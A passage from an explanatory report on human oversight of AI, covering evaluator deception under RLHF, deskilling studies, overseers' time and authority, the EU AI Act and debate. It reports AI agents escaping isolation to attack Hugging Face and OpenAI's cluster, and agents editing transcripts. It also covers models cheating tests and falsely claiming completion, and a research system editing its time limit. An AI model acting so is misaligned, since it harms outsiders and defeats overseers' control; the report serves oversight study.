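| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators tended to check a program by running a few simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues trained the model with rewards for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The wrong programs had also become harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests.

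This evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially likely to produce models that earn the reward without doing the task. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead. The miss rates may still show how often people miss errors in outputs shaped by a faulty reward, but they are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training.

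In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute considered a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on making AI systems safe while people review the results. Even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, they expect the remaining errors to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

They also expect agents to make mistakes that no human researcher would make and that reviewers have had no practice spotting. For example, an agent writing a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) might name the file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Adding reviewers may not help much if they all share blind spots.

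Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These figures show that models misrepresent their work, but they are not examples of errors that people miss, because the developers noticed them.

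One objection is that science works despite much poor individual judgement, because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this works only where people can test ideas safely. If a mistaken safety assessment leads a company to release a dangerous system, the correction may come too late. This is a good reply for such systems, but it has less force for everyday uses of AI, where most failures are survivable and people can learn from them.

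Another objection is that, instead of training on approval, developers can train models on problems with verifiable answers and hope that good judgement carries over to tasks that people can't check. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm that it does without some way of checking the harder task. They don't regard models' skill at writing as evidence that judgement carries over, because people can judge writing well enough to train models on it directly. Even on problems with verifiable answers, training against a set of tests leaves behind the errors that the tests don't detect.

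The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with human work. Human researchers also write to persuade reviewers, and they make errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues say that AI-generated research could contain more errors after review than equivalent human research, but they give no measurements of either. They propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them. Errors that an agent hides on request may differ from those that training leaves behind. Researchers would therefore also need to give the same reviewers an agent's work from before and after training, in which someone else has already identified the errors, and compare how many the reviewers miss.

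## How relying on AI weakens overseers' skills

Overseers may lose the ability to recognise an AI system's errors over time if the system takes over the work that maintained their skills. Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the automatic controls and take over when the controls failed, but automation had removed the daily practice that operators needed to take over.

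Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while novices overshoot and correct back and forth. Bainbridge argued that a former expert who has only been watching may perform like a novice, and may then struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. These operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

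Better automation weakens operators' skills further because it gives them less practice. Suppose a plant has 200 disturbances a year. The operator handles 20 of them if automation handles 90%, but only two if it handles 99%, and those two are probably the ones the designers didn't foresee. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

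Her argument covers three effects that call for different remedies:

| Effect | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of an existing skill | A doctor finds fewer growths when the software is off | Regular practice |
| Failure to acquire a skill | A new programmer lets an AI system write all the code | Doing some of the work while learning |
| Loss of awareness of the current situation | An expert returns to an agent's work and doesn't know what it has changed | Time and information to catch up |

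The effects of never learning a skill may take the longest to show. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. The same may be true of AI. The very experienced radiologists who best resisted wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment presumably learned much of their skill without AI tools.

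### Experienced doctors without their software

*Augmentation or erosion* found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had an average of almost 28 years of experience. The doctors inspect the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

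In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unaided colonoscopies from roughly three months before the change with those from three months after:

| Unaided colonoscopies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
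| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Share that found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Average number of adenomas found | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average number of advanced adenomas found | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5). The drop in the average number of adenomas could be due to chance. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

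The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so a seasonal change or other trend could explain the fall. The later patients were also slightly younger and more often male. The association remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The study also cannot show whether the doctors lost skill or just searched less thoroughly. A change of habit seems more likely, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible (Fortune, 2025).

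Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. The less experienced group gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

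Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. And if the Polish doctors were missing mainly small adenomas, a measure that excludes polyps under 5 mm would not show it. The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors.

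A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered three years and found no decline in unaided detection. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve anyway over such a long period. On this evidence, relying on AI may well make experts less thorough when the AI is switched off, but there is little sign so far of a lasting loss of skill.

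### Programmers learning with AI

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill, because researchers can randomly assign who has AI while learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested finding bugs, reading code and understanding the library's concepts.

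The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the difference as 17%, and Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports averages of 50% and 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, though that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding bugs. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

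Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the study is good evidence that access to AI reduced what these programmers learned that day. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study can't show whether the difference lasts. It also didn't test whether the programmers could oversee an AI system. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which people can use without having to formulate questions, but they tested only a chat assistant.

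How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Twelve programmers relied on it to write or debug their code and averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another 12 asked it about concepts or had it explain its code, and they averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The programmers chose their own approach, so the second group may have been more able or more interested to begin with.

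Two other studies also link some uses of AI to weaker learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a phase in which they could ask for AI help. It associated weaker learning with help that replaced their own reasoning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025, and identified a pattern in their practice records that it linked to AI use. The pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. This study is observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the slower improvement.

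### Losing track of what the system is doing

An overseer can keep all their skill and still not know what the system is currently doing. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, which Mitchell and colleagues define as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of one's surroundings. Bainbridge described something similar in plant operators, who kept in mind a set of predictions and decisions about the process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift because this knowledge took time to build up. Someone who has to take over suddenly has much less of it to act on.

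Alexey Grigorev let a coding agent delete his database. He already taught Terraform, so more practice with it would probably not have prevented the mistake.

Bainbridge pointed out that automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A coding agent that keeps working around a failing component could hide a fault in the same way. Making the overseer keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

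For AI agents, the evidence is mostly descriptive. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to fix even simple problems. Researchers could learn more by interrupting overseers at random, asking them what the agent has changed and what it will do next, and timing how long they need to find out.

### Do agents degrade their own overseers?

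Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". When AI agents rarely need intervention, people get less practice and have less reason to follow the work. They then rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Their careless approvals may shape the training of later systems.

Mitchell and colleagues rely on earlier findings and report no new experiment. They cite, among other things, declines in skill and critical thinking among people who use automation, developers' accounts of how tedious supervision is, and weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. They infer that these effects carry over to the use of agents and reinforce one another, and they call the feedback loop through training "potential".

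The weakest step in this argument is applying evidence about people who use AI to people who oversee it. The essay writers and the programmers learning Trio were using AI to do their own work, and the Polish doctors still carried out every colonoscopy themselves. Someone who reviews an agent's code all day may get worse at writing code but better at reading it. Shen and Tamkin also note that surveys linking AI use to poorer critical thinking can't show which causes which.

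Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons to think overseeing agents is hard, but they don't show that overseers get worse at it.

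A direct test would randomly assign experienced programmers either to supervise agents or to write code themselves for several months, then ask both groups to find planted errors. Current data fall far short of this, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Large datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but don't measure learning, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

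### Whether overseers need the skills they lose

Losing a skill matters less if the overseer no longer needs it. A programmer who reviews an agent's code can look up the syntax of a command, and Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly for this reason. But the programmers who worked with AI did worse on the skills the researchers considered most useful for supervision, especially finding bugs, which suggests that people learn to check work partly by doing that work themselves.

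The skill an overseer needs also depends on what happens when the system fails. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically if doing so is easy and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to be kept under control. Someone who can safely pause a coding agent has time to investigate or call an expert, but still needs enough skill to know when to pause it.

Another reply is that the outcome matters more than the skill. In reactions to the Polish study collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert summarised this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified". Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic's detection rate rose by 8.1 points with the software and fell by six points without it, its overall rate would still improve as long as doctors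 used the software in more than about 43% of colonoscopies. But the experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from the software, so any loss of unaided skill would lower their overall detection rate.

Even where overall results improve, doctors may become less able to catch the software's mistakes. The same expert gave this as the counterargument because a biased system could repeat an error on a massive scale if nobody supervised it.

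### Keeping skills in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly during each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching to manual control. Mitchell and colleagues likewise propose that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations rotate them between assisted and unassisted work, but they don't test either proposal.

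In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of the colonoscopies without the software after it was introduced, yet they found fewer adenomas in these than before. If the software caused the decline, alternating between aided and unaided work did not prevent it. Perhaps the doctors also needed feedback. Bainbridge argued that operators develop their knowledge of a process only by using it and learning whether it worked, and a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out. Clinics could test whether feedback helps by having doctors examine recorded colonoscopies unaided and then showing them what they missed.

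People may use AI during scheduled practice that is meant to be unaided. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of participants used AI despite strict instructions not to. Employers may also be tempted to skip practice, although the lost output can be small. If AI doubles a programmer's output, working unaided one day in ten reduces that output by only about 5%.

Aviation is the usual model for this kind of practice. Airline pilots train regularly in simulators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that knowledge workers need structured practice without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. The article gives no evidence of how well this practice works for pilots, or that it would work for people who oversee AI.

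Simulators let people rehearse emergencies that rarely arise in ordinary unaided work. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody knows about, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. This advice is especially relevant to AI agents, because a new version may fail in ways the old exercises don't cover. An organisation could have overseers work through past incidents in a copy of its systems, then measure whether in later work they catch faults they hadn't rehearsed. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this with overseers of AI agents.

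Another possibility is to change how people use AI while they learn. Programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts finished the Trio tasks in 22 minutes on average and scored 65% on the quiz, while those who delegated everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Some AI products already offer learning modes meant to encourage this kind of use. To find out whether these modes work, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a way of using AI and test them again months later.

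Organisations also need a way to notice when skills decline. The Polish researchers could look for a decline only because the doctors still did some colonoscopies without the software and the centres had records from before they adopted it. A company whose staff never work without AI could not make this comparison.

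## Whether overseers have the time and authority to intervene

An overseer can notice and understand a fault in an AI agent's actions and still fail to prevent the harm. The agent may have finished before anyone looks, the overseer may have no way to stop it, or the overseer may not stop it because they expect a reprimand.

An intervention works only if it is quick enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done

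Authority to intervene matters partly because it saves time. Suppose an agent will delete a company's records in 40 minutes. An alert goes off after 10 minutes, the engineer on call takes 15 minutes to understand it, and halting the agent takes another 5. If she is allowed to halt it herself, she has 10 minutes to spare. If she must first spend 20 minutes finding a manager to approve the halt, she is 10 minutes too late, even though she is just as attentive and skilled.

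Two incidents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, show how long the first two steps can take in practice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the tests without some of its usual safeguards, so as to measure the models' full ability, in an environment that was meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described what people and monitoring tools had noticed, and when:

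| Date | What people or tools noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
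| 5 July | An alert after an outage led responders to signs that someone had taken over a shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline and tightened access, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the tests |
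| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and went public a day later |

The agents left an unusually full record. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, draws on over 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' chains of thought. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

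Hardly anyone seems to have read OpenAI's record while the agents were producing it. OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read models' chains of thought on many training runs and most of its internal coding. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the monitors did not run on these tests. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a tool that watched for signs of a security breach, such as odd network traffic, and did not read what the agents wrote.

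The attack went unnoticed mainly because nobody looked at the board. There was so much material that METR's investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. But reading a small sample would very likely have revealed the attack. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack, so someone who opened ten at random would have had a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one that did. The reader might not have understood it at once, because many messages were in a cramped shorthand, and an attack that took up one message in 10,000 would have been much harder to find.

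METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered parts of what was shown, though only in small tests. It could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden changes. Anyone who checks such transcripts afterwards has to consider that the system may have edited them.

OpenAI learned of the attack largely through other people and other events. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI saw no connection at first. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up an OpenAI address. Meanwhile, between 13 and 19 July, the agents worked against OpenAI's internal network,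 and by the end they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The table suggests that the biggest gap was between the people who had information and the people who could act on it. A team knew about the message board in May. In early July, others used their authority to shut down a compromised service, but they didn't appreciate what the message board meant, and testing resumed two days later. The responders on 27 June had found the board and could have recommended a halt, two weeks before the attack. Halting that test might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI launched the agents responsible from 7 July onwards. But it might have led someone to ask why supposedly isolated agents were talking to each other.

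OpenAI has since connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that pages staff at any hour. Paging at any hour seems sensible because the attack started on a weekend, and 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

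That claim is plausible, but it rests on OpenAI's own tests, run after it had improved its monitors with hindsight. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. An alert also achieves little if the people who receive it let the activity continue, as they did on 27 June. Requiring them to pause the activity when they are in doubt may therefore be the more important change.

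### The Medicare files

The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The notification came 84 days after the event. At least 44 days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least another ten before it told the government. Live monitoring could shorten the first delay but not the second, which depends on whether someone has the job of telling the people affected and the authority to do it promptly. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI contacted the other company on the day it made the connection. Its plans after that incident include deciding in advance who coordinates such notifications.

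These dates show that nobody at OpenAI, however skilled, could have intervened in time, because nobody there knew about the incident until weeks later. They do not show what OpenAI had recorded or whether anything was monitoring the agent. If the files contained personal information, no later action could undo the disclosure, but an earlier warning would have given the government more time to limit the consequences.

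### Checking afterwards, watching live and steering

An overseer can reduce these delays by reading records sooner, watching the agent as it works, or limiting in advance what it can do. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls these practices post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering. The paper draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents perform ordinary research tasks.

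One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the accepted range and the agent would have passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

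Checking afterwards worked well here because the scientists could discard the result and lost little by finding the problem late. It also took effort, since checking only the answer would have missed the fault. Even trivial tasks can take a lot of effort to check. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At an ordinary reading speed, an overseer would need about half an hour to read them and check one short answer.

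Someone who watches live has to interpret the same material while the agent keeps working and may change its plan. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing overseers a few cues they can act on and leaving out most of the rest. Their example is a graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't follow this pattern, a scientist can see at a glance that something went wrong at an earlier stage.

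A cue like this catches only some kinds of error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look right. The scientists also ran the tasks and examined the results later, without watching the agents continuously. So the example shows what a good cue for live watching might look like, but doesn't test whether people would notice it in time.

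Steering avoids the problem of reaction time because the overseer acts first, for example by restricting which folders an agent can open or by explaining how to do the task. But the overseer has to foresee what could go wrong. The scientists disagreed about how much to put in their instructions. If they gave detailed instructions, they risked doing the agent's thinking for it, but if they gave brief ones, the agent had to guess the method. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

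An overseer who sets a limit also needs to know that the agent can't remove it. Passi and Singh report that when experiments run by The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's research system, went past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it. OpenAI's isolated test environment was a similar limit, and it also failed.

Some evidence suggests that steering can have a large effect. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure outside its task. The instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT customers could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, which had deliberately left these protections out of the original tests. But a reduction near that size would be hard to achieve by asking people to react faster.

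Passi and Singh consider all three practices necessary, which seems right, although they studied few settings and did not measure how many failures each practice catches. Which practice deserves the most effort depends on whether the harm is reversible. Checking afterwards suits a faulty analysis that someone can rerun, but the disclosure of private files has to be prevented mainly by steering or by approval before the action.

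### Four conditions for an effective overseer

When live intervention is needed, the overseer has to be in a position to carry it out. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for this, which the opening section introduced briefly. They cover much the same ground as the five preconditions discussed there, but describe the overseer instead of the steps of a successful intervention:

- *Causal power* is the power to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world. For a factory robot this may require a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.
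- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk, the available interventions and their likely effects.
- *Self-control* means being able to choose any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion can remove it, but speed alone does not. Someone who slams the stop button by reflex as a robot is about to injure a worker still counts as being in control.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. Someone who overrides an admissions tool in order to exclude applicants of a particular race has the first three conditions but not this one.

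An overseer is effective only if all four conditions hold. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much of each condition is enough depends on the setting. They don't list competence as a separate condition because they think it works through the others, by helping overseers understand the situation and use their power well.

Time pressure can undermine two of the conditions at once. An overseer with only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not be able to find out what is happening. If the option to override an output disappears in a fraction of a second, the overseer doesn't really have the power to use it.

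Under this definition, several people can share responsibility, but each must meet the conditions individually. Sterz and colleagues leave out group responsibility for simplicity, though they say the definition could be adapted to include it. Large organisations, however, divide the work. Before the attack on Hugging Face, one group at OpenAI had some of the knowledge and another had the power to shut systems down, so the company as a whole came closer to meeting the conditions than any single overseer did.

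It can also happen that one organisation knows about an attack and another has the power to stop it. Hugging Face knew about the attack and cut off access to its own systems on 13 July, but it could not stop the agents. OpenAI could have stopped them but did not know that they were attacking anyone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, argues that this problem grows as agents interact across organisational boundaries, because the controls move out of any one organisation's reach. It also warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

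Even within one company, an order to stop may take time to carry out. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the agents' family of models. On 29 July OpenAI found another version still running and shut that down too. It is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company.

### When stopping is punished

An overseer with a working stop button may still decide not to press it. Suppose a needless pause costs a company $20,000 and a missed incident costs $5 million. The company should want a pause whenever the chance that an alert is real exceeds 0.4%. But if a missed incident would hurt the engineer on call only five times as much as a needless pause, it is in her interest to pause only when that chance exceeds about 17%. If the chance were 5%, she would let the agent run, at an expected cost to the company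 of $250,000.

Even a mild penalty can deter overseers from intervening. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report each time they override a system may avoid overriding it if they fear they can't justify the decision. Having to explain their decisions can also make overseers more careful, so a reporting requirement could improve or worsen oversight. An organisation could ask for an explanation both when someone acts on a serious alert and when someone dismisses it.

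Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff no longer need to prove that a severe alert is real before pausing the activity, but letting it continue requires a justification. The rule may work less well if alerts are usually false and pauses are expensive, since managers will then want staff to find reasons to continue. OpenAI says its pauses after the incident came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

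A conflict between two roles can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who has to choose the best candidates and also make sure that the hiring software is fair. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to interview people who look less suitable, the manager has the power to intervene but also a reason not to. Giving the two jobs to different people would remove the conflict, though the person responsible for fairness would need enough authority to overrule the person choosing candidates.

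Passi and Singh want organisations to specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. They also want oversight to count as part of a person's workload, with its own time, training and staff. Otherwise users risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others caused.

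### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires several of these conditions for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support.

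Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final text of the Act with their four conditions:

| Condition | Closest requirements in the Act |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can halt the system with a stop button or something similar (Article 14). They have the necessary authority (Article 26) |
| Epistemic access | Overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor it and interpret its output (Article 14). They have the necessary competence and training (Article 26) |
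| Self-control | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias and decide not to use the system (Article 14) |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent, although large penalties give organisations a reason to comply |

The EU AI Act covers overseers' authority fairly well, but their time less well. Article 14 lists abilities that overseers must have but sets no limit on how long an intervention may take, and everything on the list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". An organisation would have to infer a time requirement. It could argue that oversight is not effective if the stop button works too late, or that the "support" in Article 26 includes enough time to do the job. Neither article expressly protects an overseer who stops a system and turns out to be wrong.

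Sterz and colleagues also find the list uneven, because it includes something as specific as a stop button alongside something as vague as understanding a system's limitations. It includes automation bias but no other bias, and leaves out exhaustion and motivation. It requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output, but not to understand its input.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

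These duties probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's tests even if they had been in force. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The Hugging Face incident shows that a system can harm outsiders at that stage too.

### Whether such rules legitimise flawed systems

Green argues that requiring human oversight makes flawed systems acceptable without evidence that the oversight works, a criticism that applies directly to a law like this. Other critics, as well as Sterz and colleagues, discuss the irony that organisations often adopt an AI system because they hope it will decide better than human experts, then rely on those same experts to catch its mistakes.

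If this criticism is right, also requiring that overseers have authority might make matters worse. A hospital has a stronger defence when a diagnostic tool harms someone if it can show that its doctors are trained and free to override the tool. But doctors who have two minutes per case may never use that freedom, in which case their formal authority would protect the hospital more than its patients.

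Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed but think dismissing it altogether would be a mistake. People sometimes catch a system's errors, and research has identified conditions that help them do so. They see the Act's demand for "effective" oversight as a minimum standard that the arrangements must meet in practice. On this reading, a company could not comply merely by naming an overseer and installing a button.

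The disagreement is then largely about who has to prove what. Green wants evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts a system. The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. Green's criticism will apply in full if the standards require training records and a stop button but no test of the people involved, though much of it will no longer apply if they require evidence that overseers reduce harm in practice. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will eventually have to define "effective", and warn that standards based on such a vague list may not survive legal scrutiny.

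Measuring how many faults an overseer catches can take thousands of cases, which a small organisation may not be able to afford. Testing whether overseers have the time and authority to intervene is easier. An organisation can stage an unannounced emergency, measure how long it takes for every copy of the system to stop, and ask whether the person on call felt able to give the order. Even one failed drill can reveal a missing permission or a system that keeps running, though one successful drill proves little. The organisation could also check what happened to the last few people who stopped a system unnecessarily, since their colleagues will have noticed how they were treated.

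## Methods that help people judge AI systems more capable than themselves

An overseer with enough time and authority must still judge whether an AI system's work is right, which gets harder as the system's capabilities exceed the overseer's. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In the usual framing, which Recchia and colleagues set out, a weak but trustworthy judge evaluates a powerful but untrusted AI system. The judge may be a person or an AI model that developers already trust. Developers want verdicts good enough to train the system on, so that training makes it safer and not merely more persuasive.

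These methods give the judge an easier job rather than making the judge as capable as the system being judged. The help usually comes from a second AI system or another copy of the same one. In a debate, the judge chooses between two opposing arguments. When an AI critic points out a fault, the judge checks whether the fault is real. To do this job well, the judge still has to check claims instead of believing the more confident speaker, and be willing to give up a first impression.

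### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Many experiments use questions about a long text that the debaters have read and the judge has not. As an invented example, suppose the text is a story and the question is why a captain turned her ship around. One answer is that she was running out of fuel. The other, which is correct, is that she had caught a passenger lying. The debate might go like this:

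1. The judge sees the question and both answers but not the story. Each of two equally capable AI debaters gets one answer to defend.
2. Both debaters write an opening argument. The debater for the fuel answer quotes a line in which the gauge reads almost empty. Its opponent quotes the captain's row with the passenger.
3. Each debater reads the other's argument and replies. The honest debater quotes the next line about the gauge, in which the captain taps the glass and the needle swings back to full.
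4. The judge picks an answer. If the debate is part of training, the debater that defended this answer gets the reward.

Researchers often run each debate twice with the answers swapped between the debaters, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), so that a judge's preference for one speaker doesn't distort the result.

The judge in this example cannot tell whether the line about the needle is in the story. If a dishonest debater can invent quotations, the judge may have to guess between two that contradict each other. Software can solve this by comparing each quotation with the text and marking the ones that match. The dishonest debater can then mislead only by quoting selectively, and its opponent can respond by quoting the passages left out. In a dispute about code, running the program might serve the same purpose. But many questions that matter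 for safety, such as whether a research plan is wise, have no equivalent check.

### Why the truth should have an advantage

Debate relies on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In a debate about a story, for example, the debater with the false answer has to make it fit the whole text, because the opponent can refute it with a single passage that contradicts it.

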